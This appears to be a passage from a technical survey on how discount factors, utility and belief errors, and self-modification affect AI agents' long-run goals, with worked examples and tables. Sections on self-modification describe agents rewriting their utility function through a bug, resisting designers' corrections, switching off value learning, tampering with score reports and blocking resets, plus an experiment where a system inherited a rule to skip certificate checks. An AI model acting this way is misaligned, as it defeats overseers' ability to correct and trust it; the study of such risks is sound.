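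The agent at the repeated fork in the previous section, with γ = 0.87, also loses much less than the bound allows. Measured with γ* = 0.99, it loses 91 units at each fork. Rewards there go up to 20 per step, so the theoretical maximum is 2,000 and the loss is under 5 per cent of it, while the bound is 90 per cent. But the best plan at the fork is worth only 191, and the agent loses nearly half of that. Tětek and colleagues accept measuring the loss against either the theoretical maximum or the highest value attainable in the situation, and the second is often more informative.

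The bound applies from every state the agent reaches, with or without self-modification, but this doesn't rule out lasting damage. Once an agent has taken the early plan and used up its rewards, no agent could earn more reward from there, so its loss measured from that point is zero even though it receives nothing.

A mismatch can be more dangerous when the limit on each step's utility grows over time instead of staying at 1. If the limit grows by a factor μ per step, Tětek and colleagues multiply the discount factor by μ, which works as long as the product stays below 1. With growth of 0.5 per cent per step, factors of 0.98 and 0.99 become about 0.985 and 0.995. The ratio r then falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and the largest share of value that can be lost rises from 42 to 59 per cent.

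Facts about the environment can also lower the bound. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), study agents with accurate models and horizons that are too short. One of their bounds uses two quantities. The first, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states when the agent acts optimally for γ. The second, α, is the most that a change of action can alter the probabilities of the next state, from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete control. The loss is then at most:

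ακ(γ* − γ) / ((1−γ*)(1 − (1−α)γ*))

For γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1, κ can be as large as 10. With κ = 10 and α = 1, the formula gives 90, the same as the older bound. If the best state is worth only one step's maximum reward more than the worst, then κ = 1 and the agent can lose at most 9. If actions don't affect which state comes next, even a myopic agent acts optimally, so the loss is zero.

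Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, tighten this bound by counting only the states where the short-horizon policy and the correct one choose different actions. Their bound falls to zero once γ passes the Blackwell discount factor, since the two policies are then the same. They also generated 10,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and three possible next states per action. Even myopic agents lost, on average, no more than about 4 per cent of the value achievable from the worst starting state.

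That average is reassuring only for environments of this kind. When transitions are random, a bad choice rarely keeps an agent out of the good states for long, so the irreversible choices behind the worst case are uncommon. Lefebvre and Durand also judged each policy by the environment's own Blackwell discount factor, which was well below 0.99 in many of the environments and so made the mismatch smaller. Losses could be much larger in a task with permanent consequences and a long correct horizon.

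### Wrong utilities and wrong beliefs

Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent has the correct discount factor but its utility for each step is off by at most ε, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in discounted value, which is a share 2ε of the maximum possible, 1/(1−γ). The factor of 2 arises because the agent can overrate its own plan by ε per step and underrate the best plan by the same amount. The bound is tight. If one action is worth 1 and another 1 − 2ε, an agent that values both at 1 − ε may take the worse one every time and lose 2ε at each step.

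An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 can lose as much value as one that misjudges the utility of every step by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Planning with 0.989 is comparable to an error of about 0.03 in every utility. How far ahead the agent looks affects the share of the maximum value it can lose to a wrong discount factor, but not the share it can lose to a given error in utilities.

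Wrong beliefs about the environment reduce value more as the horizon grows. If ε is the largest error in the probability that the agent gives to any set of possible next observations, the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)), or 2γε/(1−γ+γε) as a share of the maximum value. For ε = 0.01, this share is about 17 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 per cent at γ = 0.99. The bound is tight only up to a factor of 2, so the true worst case could be as low as half of each figure.

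Small risks add up over many steps. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks for good. One way of running it is safe, and another has a 2 per cent chance of breaking it at each step. An agent that believes both carry a 1 per cent risk may choose the dangerous one. It then loses about 15 per cent of the maximum discounted value at γ = 0.9 and about two thirds at γ = 0.99.

Errors that vary at random from step to step do not simply cancel out. Tětek and colleagues give an environment in which random errors of size ε in the utilities still cause, on average, a quarter of the worst-case loss. For random errors in beliefs, they find an average loss within a factor of 16 of the bound. An optimiser picks whatever looks best, so it tends to pick options it has overrated. Errors from a wrong γ have even less chance to cancel, because the same γ distorts every comparison in the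 same direction.

For an agent with several of these faults, Tětek and colleagues add the bounds for each fault, using the agent's own γ for the utility and belief terms. Lowering γ shrinks those terms but raises the impatience term, so they note that changing the discount factor can sometimes improve the overall guarantee. Suppose γ* = 0.99 and the belief error is 0.01. The bound on lost value is 99.5 out of 100 for an agent with the correct factor, but about 75 for an agent with γ = 0.98. Measuring the belief term by γ* as well raises the second figure to about 88, still below 99.5. An agent with inaccurate beliefs can therefore have a better guarantee when its discount factor is somewhat too low than when it is correct.

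## When self-modification preserves a goal and when it erodes it

The agents considered so far never change how they choose. An agent that can alter its own code might end up with a different goal, a different discount factor, or both. Tětek and colleagues also count indirect routes as self-modification, such as influencing a human operator, exploiting a bug or shaping the development of a later system.

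### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will try to protect its utility function from modification. He gave a short version at a conference the following year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to a system's own software affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm therefore helps it from then on, which gives it a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that subtly alters its goals does lasting damage, as judged by its current goals. In his example, a book-loving agent acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist, and then works against everything it had wanted.

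The argument also applies to discount factors, because γ helps determine how an agent ranks whole futures. An agent with γ = 0.9 does best, by its own measure, if its later selves also plan with γ = 0.9.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. A utility function can refer to itself, as when an agent's goal is for its stored utility function to have the value zero, which it can achieve only by changing that function. An agent that is short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might also adopt a taste for costly retaliation and reveal it to its rivals to deter them. This last exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, could apply to discounting, since an agent might gain by becoming more patient if others would deal only with patient partners.

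### A model in which each action picks the next policy

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. Each action in their model has two parts, one that affects the world and one that names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its current policy leaves itself unchanged. In a variant, the agent instead picks its next utility function, and its later self acts optimally for that function.

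Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any step, which they admit overestimates its ability to self-modify. They also assume that utilities and observations depend only on what the agent does in the world, not on the modifications themselves. This rules out cases like Shulman's, where others react to the change. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a program that updates its estimates from experience still follows one fixed rule for choosing actions based on its history.

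Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 on each step. The agent finds a bug. If it types a certain command, its utility function is replaced by one that returns 1 whatever happens. To see who would use the command, suppose that an agent trying to win earns 0.6 per step on average, that an agent with the constant utility function plays carelessly and earns 0.1, and that γ = 0.9. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

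| Type of agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to act later | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of using the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later one | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The later one | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command because it scores each future by the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a constant utility of 1 is always optimal for such an agent. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving that utility, which could make it hard to stop.

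The ignorant agent is indifferent between harmless and disastrous changes to itself, because it predicts its future as though it will keep following its current policy. It may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

The realistic agent predicts that using the command would make its later self play badly, and it judges that outcome by its current goal of winning. It expects 0.6 on the current step and 0.1 on every later one, for a total of 1.5, so it doesn't use the command.

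### Why a perfect realistic agent makes only harmless changes

According to the theorem, a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal also acts optimally under every policy it later adopts, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time.

Suppose the agent's policy has been optimal up to now, and the agent is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The successor can at best equal the original policy after every other observation, since the original is optimal. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so choosing the successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy. An optimal agent therefore rejects it. Any policy the agent chooses must act optimally after every possible next observation, and the same reasoning applies to that policy's own choice of successor.

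The agent may still change itself in ways that don't make it perform worse, such as running the same policy on faster code. It may also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations the agent will never reach. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas this theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

Tětek and colleagues correct the theorem slightly, saying that the equality holds with probability 1 rather than for every sequence of observations. The correction matters only if the agent assigns zero probability to some observations, which the definitions in both papers exclude.

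Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that maximises expected original utility, so it is nearly tautological, as they admit, that the agent performs well at the start. The theorem also shows that its successors perform equally well. It doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. The chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports the score, because that changes its observations but not its utility function.

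The agent must also be able to predict what its successors will do, which is hard if they are cleverer than it is. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, points to a separate line of theory about how an agent could justify trusting successors that it can't fully simulate.

### A wrong discount factor stays wrong

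In this model, an agent with the wrong discount factor could hand control to a policy that plans with the correct one. The agent at the repeated fork plans with γ = 0.87, but the correct factor γ* is 0.99. If it keeps its factor, it will always choose the steady branch, which is worth 7.69 at γ = 0.87. If it switches to 0.99, it will then choose the slow branch, which is worth 7.60 at γ = 0.87. Because the agent compares these options using its current factor, it stays at 0.87, even though switching would raise the value at γ* from 100 to 191.

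The agent's later selves agree with this decision because a constant γ is time-consistent even when it is wrong. The theorem therefore holds whether or not γ is correct.

This is why the bound Tětek and colleagues give for an impatient agent's loss is the same with or without self-modification and does not grow over time.

But the stability that prevents drift also preserves a wrong discount factor. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers specify the initial utility function incorrectly and later want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. How strongly it resists depends on how much value it would lose, by its own measure, from the correction. At the fork, it would lose only 0.09, so a one-off reward of 0.1 would be enough to make it accept the correct factor. In other environments, by the earlier formula for agents that are too patient, an agent with γ = 0.9 could lose 99.9 per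 cent of its maximum value by letting a later self plan with 0.99.

The timing of the correction also affects how much reason the agent has to prevent it. If the correction is due in 100 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 can lose at most about 0.0003 in discounted reward, so it has almost no reason to prevent the correction.

A realistic agent may also remove features that its designers intended. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns what people value. That learning is a threat by the standard of its current utility function, so the agent has a reason to switch it off. The same would apply to an agent that is meant to learn γ* from people's feedback but evaluates every plan with its current estimate. An agent may also disable exploration, because trying unpromising actions usually lowers expected utility.

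*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that accept updates, so that an agent gains nothing by blocking a correction. For agents that can build other agents, it defines a stronger property called recursive corrigibility, which requires that a goal accept updates and that any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The paper also defines a test for whether a goal encourages an agent to seek changes to that goal. The test caps the value of a future with a changed goal at what the agent could get by keeping its current one. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal rewards tampering. The hedonistic chess agent fails the test because the cap reduces the value of the command from 10 to 6, which removes its advantage.

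At one discount factor, γ = 0, even a perfect optimiser has no reason to preserve its goals. It gives no weight to anything its later selves do, so every successor looks equally good to it, and it is as indifferent to self-modification as the ignorant agent.

### An agent that is only nearly optimal

A perfect optimiser with γ above 0 rejects a bad successor no matter how small the discounted loss, but a slightly less exact agent might accept one. Tětek and colleagues call an agent an ε-optimiser if, by its own measure, its choice is worth at most ε less than the best available.

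Suppose such an agent chooses a successor that will have lost its way by step t, and that the expected loss, measured afresh at step t, is δ. At step 1, this loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's choice is within its tolerance as long as that is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. No agent can lose more than the maximum value, 1/(1−γ), so the expected loss at step t is at most:

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ))

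The bound grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor of γ of this bound. In their construction, the agent has two actions, a good one that gives a utility of 1 and a bad one that gives 0, and nothing else happens. The first policy takes the good action and hands over to a second policy, which does the same with a third, and so on. After a certain number of steps, every policy takes the bad action.

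With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the chain can turn bad after 66 steps. Earning nothing from step 67 onwards reduces the discounted value at step 1 by 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the tolerance, but it reduces the value at step 67 by the full 10. This is goal drift as well as lost reward, because the later policies would take the bad action even in the agent's first situation.

The number of steps before the bound reaches the maximum is ln((1−γ)ε)/ln γ:

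| γ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 109 | 153 |
| 0.99 | 916 | 1,375 | 1,833 |
| 0.999 | 11,507 | 16,110 | 20,713 |

Making the agent a better optimiser does little to delay goal erosion. Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 only roughly doubles the number of steps, whereas raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by at least 12.

Part of the effect of γ comes from measuring ε in absolute terms, since 0.01 is a thousandth of the maximum value at γ = 0.9 but only a ten-thousandth at γ = 0.99. If ε is a thousandth of the maximum in both cases, the bound reaches the maximum after 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and 687 steps at γ = 0.99. Both times are about ten half-lives of the discount weight, but the half-life is shorter at a lower γ, so the possible deterioration is still faster.

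### Why people may not share the agent's indifference

The agent tolerates the bad successor because it discounts the damage more heavily than people with a higher discount factor do. If an agent with γ = 0.9 earns nothing from step 67 onwards, the loss, valued at step 1, is 0.0096 out of 10. For people with γ* = 0.99, the same loss is about 52 out of 100, and for people with γ* = 0.999, it is 936 out of 1,000.

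If a loss of this kind is a share s of the maximum by the agent's measure, it is a share sʳ by the people's measure, where r is again the agent's half-life divided by the correct one. (This follows from the construction but isn't stated in the paper.) When r is small, even a tiny s gives a large share by the people's measure.

A wrong discount factor therefore contributes to drift but does not cause it alone. Suppose the correct discount factor γ* is 0.99 and the optimisation error ε is 0.01. Counted from the start, an agent that also plans with 0.99 can lose at most 0.01 through imperfect optimisation, while an agent that plans with 0.9 can lose 52. If the second agent optimised perfectly, it could still lose a lot through impatience, but its successors would choose no worse than it does.

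Tětek and colleagues accept that the deterioration needn't worry anyone who cares only about utility discounted from the start. But they think designers probably care about the long run and have added the discount factor for convenience. Even when γ is correct for the people who launch the agent, others will have to live with its later versions, and someone who starts counting utility at step 67 loses all of it, whatever discount factor they use.

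As found earlier, lowering γ can sometimes improve an agent's overall guarantee, but it also looks less attractive once the agent can modify itself, because the self-modification term grows faster at a lower γ. For ε = 0.01, that term after 390 steps is about 0.5 at γ = 0.99 and about 26 at γ = 0.98.

The bound is an average over what the agent might observe, so a single run can go wrong much sooner. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent's first observation is a rare one, and its successor earns nothing for ever after seeing it. With γ = 0.9, the successor's expected cost is 0.009, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may choose it. In the unlucky run, the agent loses everything from the second step. (The paper's own version of this example swaps the rare observation with the common one, which would put the agent far outside its tolerance.)

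Self-modification matters here because it changes how often the agent must choose within ε of the best option. An ε-optimiser that can't modify itself must do so in every situation, including the one at step 67, so a programmer's fixed policy that turns bad after 66 steps wouldn't qualify. A self-modifying agent only has to do so in its first choice, because its successors make the rest. That first choice can determine the distant future, even though the agent gives that future almost no weight when it chooses.

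### What the result assumes

The ε-optimiser bound is a worst case. The agent isn't precise enough to rule out a bad successor, but nothing draws it towards one, and in many environments it might happen to choose a good one. Tětek and colleagues say their results don't imply that every such agent will perform this poorly. They suspect that more realistic kinds of error would produce a similar long-run pattern, but they don't prove it.

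Their model also strictly limits the size of the error, whereas a real system might usually choose well and occasionally make a large mistake. They suggest studying errors that are negligible on average but vary a lot. They also ask whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. It might be, but its reasoning about self-modification would be subject to the same errors as the rest of its reasoning.

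Both papers assume that the agent can make any modification at any time. If its ability to modify itself is limited, the upper bounds on its losses still hold, but the chain of bad policies may not be available. Tětek and colleagues respond that an agent in a complex environment could turn a limited ability into an almost unlimited one over a long period.

Designers could try to prevent the problem with a utility function that penalizes self-modification. Everitt and colleagues point out that this would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only those.

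The assumption that nobody corrects the agent may matter most. Suppose operators restored the original policy of an agent with γ = 0.9 every 22 steps, and that policy was still within 0.01 of the best each time. The bound on expected loss would reach only about 0.1 before the next reset, instead of 10. This requires that the agent not prevent the reset. Tětek and colleagues describe reliable correction of powerful AI as far from solved, and present their result as a further reason to work on it.

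Finally, both models separate the agent from its environment and represent self-modification as a special kind of action. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. When a robot changes its processor's temperature or its operator's opinions, it may be unclear whether the robot has modified itself.

### The timing objection

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual form of Omohundro's argument, that a system devoted to maximising its utility function will never choose an action it can predict would alter that function. Another objection, a philosophical one, comes from Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), who deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires the system to avoid such actions.

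Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. Suppose an agent aims to fill a reservoir by tomorrow night, does all of today's pumping, and deletes the aim this evening. It won't pump tomorrow, but by then it will no longer have the aim. According to Southan and colleagues, the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

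An obvious reply is that the agent goes wrong when it deletes its goal, because it still aims to fill the reservoir at that moment and can predict that the deletion will leave the reservoir half empty. Selling the pump would have the same effect, and people would call that irrational. Defenders of the timing argument therefore have to treat the goal differently from the pump. They can say that an agent that sells the pump will fail at a goal it still has, whereas one that deletes the goal will have no such goal to fail at.

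The dispute is about whether an agent is irrational when it chooses an action that defeats its present goal, or only when it fails to pursue a goal it has. The reply seems stronger for agents that plan, because an agent that compares whole futures by its present goal already has a reason to reject the one with the half-empty reservoir. It doesn't need a separate rule for keeping its goals.

This is how Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent, so the objection doesn't refute their theorem. The theorem is about what maximises a given discounted sum, not whether every rational agent must maximise one. The timing argument does, however, count against the broader claim that any intelligent system will preserve its goals, whatever its design. It shows only that an agent could abandon its goals without failing at means-rationality, not that it will.

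Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a conclusion between the two. He uses decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to do if their desires were chosen at random, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires, which is a weaker claim than Omohundro's near-universal drive. For designers, how a particular system evaluates its future matters more. If the system compares futures using its present discount factor, it has a reason to keep that factor, whether or not it is rationally required to.

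### Later theorems and experiments

More recent theoretical work has mostly been about what limits would keep self-modification safe. An agent that can rewrite itself may enlarge the set of models it can end up using. A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough examples, a learner will probably find a model with a small error, whatever the distribution of the data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the models the agent can reach have bounded capacity, meaning a limit on how many different patterns they can fit.

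It also gives a practical rule, under which the agent accepts a change only if it improves performance on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the model's capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data. Under the paper's assumptions, each accepted change reduces the true error. This rule would prevent some kinds of deterioration, but it could miss a policy that behaves well now and turns bad after 66 steps, unless the validation data included later behaviour.

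*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same idea to human correction. If an agent's changes to itself expand its capacity without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise to new situations. Operators could then lose control of an agent that never tried to resist them. This makes it less likely that regular correction would stop the drift of an ε-optimiser, because the corrections might work less well as the agent changes.

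*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes giving an agent an extra goal that steers how its other goals change. It uses the contraction mapping theorem, under which repeated rounds of change converge on a single point if each round brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Goals that changed this way would stabilise. By contrast, the loss an ε-optimiser tolerates grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step. A second version of the proposal lets goals evolve at a moderate pace.

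Researchers have begun to measure drift directly in self-improving systems built from language models. *SAHOO* (2026) combines several signals into a "Goal Drift Index", uses calibration data to set how much drift to tolerate, and tests the method on three types of task. Pu and colleagues report other studies in which models, memories, tools or workflows got worse over successive updates.

Roesner and Kohno (2026) showed that a self-modifying system can pass an error on to its later versions. They used Hyperagents, in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement, and planted tasks involving untrustworthy security certificates in its benchmark. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark.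 Like a wrong γ, the error persisted because the system's own measure of success did not penalize it.

Another experiment in the survey resembles the hedonistic chess agent. Researchers let a system's skills and its evaluator develop together and removed the evaluator's fixed reference points. One of the evaluator's measures ended up passing almost every case. The theorem's hedonistic agent deliberately chooses a generous utility function, whereas this measure may have become more lenient unintentionally.

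These studies don't measure ε or vary a discount factor, so they can't confirm or refute the bound. Pu and colleagues describe the theorems of both papers as conditional results about formal models. They consider it an open question whether goals and constraints persist when systems based on language models revise and reuse their own improvement methods over long sequences of updates. Short experiments may not settle this question, because in the worst case that Tětek and colleagues construct, tests of the agent's behaviour during its first 66 steps would find nothing wrong.

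## Discount functions that make an agent change its plans

An agent that discounts by some rule other than a constant γ may make a plan and then depart from it without having learned anything new. This drift can occur even if the agent optimises well and never rewrites itself.

### A preference reversal

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that multiplies the value of money due in t days by 1/(1+t), the simplest hyperbolic rule. On Monday the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values the 16 in full and the 30 at 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. Economists call this change a preference reversal.

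The rewards stay the same, but their relative weights change between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, a reward on Wednesday counts for two thirds as much as one on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it counts for only half as much. The agent therefore reverses its choice whenever the sooner reward is between 15 and 20. The range is wider when the agent plans further ahead. Ten days ahead, it would plan to wait for the 30 if the sooner reward were below 27.5, but on the day it would still take any sooner reward above 15.

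An agent with a constant γ does not reverse its plans in this way. It plans to wait if γ = 0.6 and to take the 16 if γ = 0.5, and in both cases it follows its plan.

A reversal can leave an agent with the outcome it originally ranked lowest. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. If the agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t), buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, while staying at home is worth 0, so it buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so it goes home. It ends up with an unused membership, an outcome it valued at −1 from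 the start.

This is a form of goal drift, although the agent's code never changes. On Monday the agent acts to get the reward of 30 on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it acts to get the 16. Replaying Monday's choice wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would choose the same way again. A tester would have to ask the agent about the same rewards, due on the same dates, on two different days.

### Strotz's result

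In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proved that if an outcome's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule. He worked in continuous time, but the argument is easy to follow in discrete time steps.

Let d(t) be the weight of a reward t days away. An agent's choice between rewards one and two days away depends on the ratio d(2)/d(1). A day later, the same rewards are zero and one day away, so the choice depends on d(1)/d(0). If the two ratios differ, the agent will reverse its choice for some pair of rewards, as it did with 16 and 30 when the ratio fell from 2/3 to 1/2. A consistent agent therefore needs d(1)/d(0) = d(2)/d(1) = d(3)/d(2), and so on. If we call this common ratio γ, then d(t) is d(0) multiplied by γᵗ, which is exponential discounting.

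The result shows that each of the other discount functions leads to a reversal in at least one environment, but not necessarily in every one. For example, if one option gives a larger and earlier reward, an agent with any decreasing discount function prefers it on every day.

### Weights that change with the agent's age

Strotz's result assumes that the agent uses the same discount function throughout its life. Lattimore and Hutter dropped this assumption in 2011 and gave a cleaner proof in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013). One of their motives was that people's horizons change with age, since children plan a few months ahead and adults plan for retirement. Halevy (2005) reports in *Diminishing Impatience* that Stuart Burness had already extended Strotz's result in 1976 to weights that depend on both the planning date and the date of the outcome.

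Write w(k, t) for the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that:

w(k, t) = αₖ × w(1, t) for every t from k onwards

In words, the weights at any later step must be the original weights for the remaining dates, all scaled by the same number.

One direction of the proof is easy. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

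For the other direction, suppose the weights at step k are not proportional to the original ones. Then there are two dates, t₁ and t₂, whose relative weight has changed, so w(k, t₂)/w(k, t₁) differs from w(1, t₂)/w(1, t₁). Offer the agent a choice at step k between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂, with r halfway between the two ratios. The agent prefers the later reward when the ratio is above r and the earlier one when it is below r. It therefore ranks the two options one way at step 1 and the other way at step k. In the example of Monday and Tuesday the ratios are 2/3 and 1/2, so r is 7/12, and a choice between 17.5 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday produces a reversal. (If a date has weight at one step and none at the other, a choice between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1 on that date is enough to separate them.)

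| Rule | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+κ(t−k)) | No |
| Moving window of H steps | 1 if t−k < H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Fixed end date m | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Power | 1/t^β, with β above 1 | Yes |
| New factor at each step | γₖ^(t−k) | Only if the factors are equal |

An agent with a fixed end date becomes more short-sighted as the date approaches. If it ignores rewards after step 100, it won't begin a ten-step project at step 95. It had already planned this at step 1, so its plan hasn't changed. The drawback is that the designers have to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

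A power rule, like the growing horizon that Hutter proposed, has the opposite effect. With weights of 1/t², a reward at step 11 counts 83 per cent as much as one at step 10, and a reward at step 101 counts 98 per cent as much as one at step 100. The agent becomes more patient with age, but it remains consistent because each date's weight never changes.

The hyperbolic rule makes an agent change its plans because it measures delay from the present, which keeps moving. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent could fix this by measuring from a set date. If the agent sets its weights on Monday, then on Tuesday it still gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3. It therefore still compares 8 with 10 and waits for Wednesday.

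### A discount factor that changes

The last row of the table covers agents that discount exponentially at every step but with a factor that changes over time. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) treat the agent at each step as a separate decision maker with its own fixed factor.

Suppose an agent plans with γ = 0.9 at step 1 and with γ = 0.95 from step 5. At step 5 it must choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 ten steps later. At step 1 the later reward is worth 0.70 times as much to the agent as the earlier one, so it plans to take the 1. At step 5 the later reward is worth 1.20 times as much, so it waits for the 2. The agent has changed its plan without learning anything, even if its designers may welcome the extra patience.

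The designers could get the same patience without the inconsistency by tying each discount factor to specific time steps. The agent would know from the start to discount by 0.9 for each step before step 5 and by 0.95 for each step after it. At step 1 it would already apply 0.95 to the ten steps between the two rewards, so it would plan to wait and then do so. A rising discount factor causes drift only if the agent's earlier plans don't account for the rise.

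### An agent that always looks two steps ahead

Lattimore and Hutter show that the moving window in the table can fail badly, even though many programs plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent in their example gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At each step it can stop and collect a reward, or move on and receive nothing. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

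At the first step the agent prefers 2/3 on the next step to 1/2 now, so it moves on, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second step it prefers 3/4 on the next step to 2/3 now, so it moves on again. The agent always intends to stop on the next step, so it never stops and earns nothing.

An exponential agent in the same environment decides at the start how many times to move on. If it moves on t times and then stops, its value is:

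γᵗ × (t+1)/(t+2)

For γ = 0.9, the discounted reward for stopping at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so the agent moves on twice and then collects 3/4. For γ = 0.99, the values at t = 8 and t = 9 are exactly equal, at about 0.830, so the agent collects either 9/10 or 10/11. When the agent reaches the step at which it planned to stop, stopping is still the best choice.

Hutter's infinitely patient agent faced essentially the same choice and waited forever for a slightly larger reward. The two-step agent also waits forever, but with almost no foresight. A myopic agent does better than either because it considers only the immediate reward of 1/2 and takes it. Lengthening the window doesn't help, because an agent that gives equal weight to the next 1,000 steps always plans to stop at the end of its window, and the window moves forward with every step, so it never stops.

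Discounting within the window solves the problem in this environment. A two-step agent with γ = 0.99 compares each reward with 0.99 times the next one and stops at the same point as an agent with the same discount factor and unlimited foresight. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for games such as chess often search to a fixed depth but seldom show serious inconsistency, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

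Hyperbolic weights can also make an agent postpone something indefinitely. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) gives the example of a smoker whose cost of quitting grows by about 65 per cent per unit of time. With weights of 1/(1+s), quitting after a delay s has a discounted cost of e^(s/2)/(1+s) times today's cost, which is lowest at s = 1, where it is 0.82 times today's cost. The smoker therefore keeps planning to quit one unit of time from now until less than one unit of life remains. The smoker then prefers not to quit at all and incurs the full cost at death. A smoker who discounted exponentially would either quit at once or decide never to quit, depending on the discount rate, and would stick to that decision.

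Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, found the same pattern in a simulation. At any step their agent could take a reward of 4, or forgo rewards for several steps and collect 1,000 on the sixth. With constant discount factors from 0.1 to 1, it never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. In one of the eleven hyperbolic settings they tried, the agent planned at all 200 steps to take the 4 immediately and start towards the 1,000 on the next step. It never started, and it earned 792 in total instead of 33,000.

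The paper gives κ = 1.8 for that run, which is hard to reconcile with its formula. At κ = 1.8, the reward of 1,000 is worth 100 if the agent starts now and about 85 if it starts a step later, so an extra reward of 4 shouldn't be enough to make it wait. Either the printed settings or the approximate planning method must explain the difference. The pattern itself still follows from hyperbolic weights. If the large reward is 150 instead of 1,000, starting now is worth about 16.1 over the planner's ten-step horizon, while taking the 4 first is worth about 17.5.

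### Why small inconsistencies cost little

No computer stores γᵗ exactly, so rounding makes even an exponential agent slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this does little harm. They measure regret by the agent's weights at step 1, as the value of its best plan minus the value of what it will actually do. Let Δₖ be the total change in the weights between step k and step k+1, found by adding up the absolute differences for every date still ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then:

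regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁

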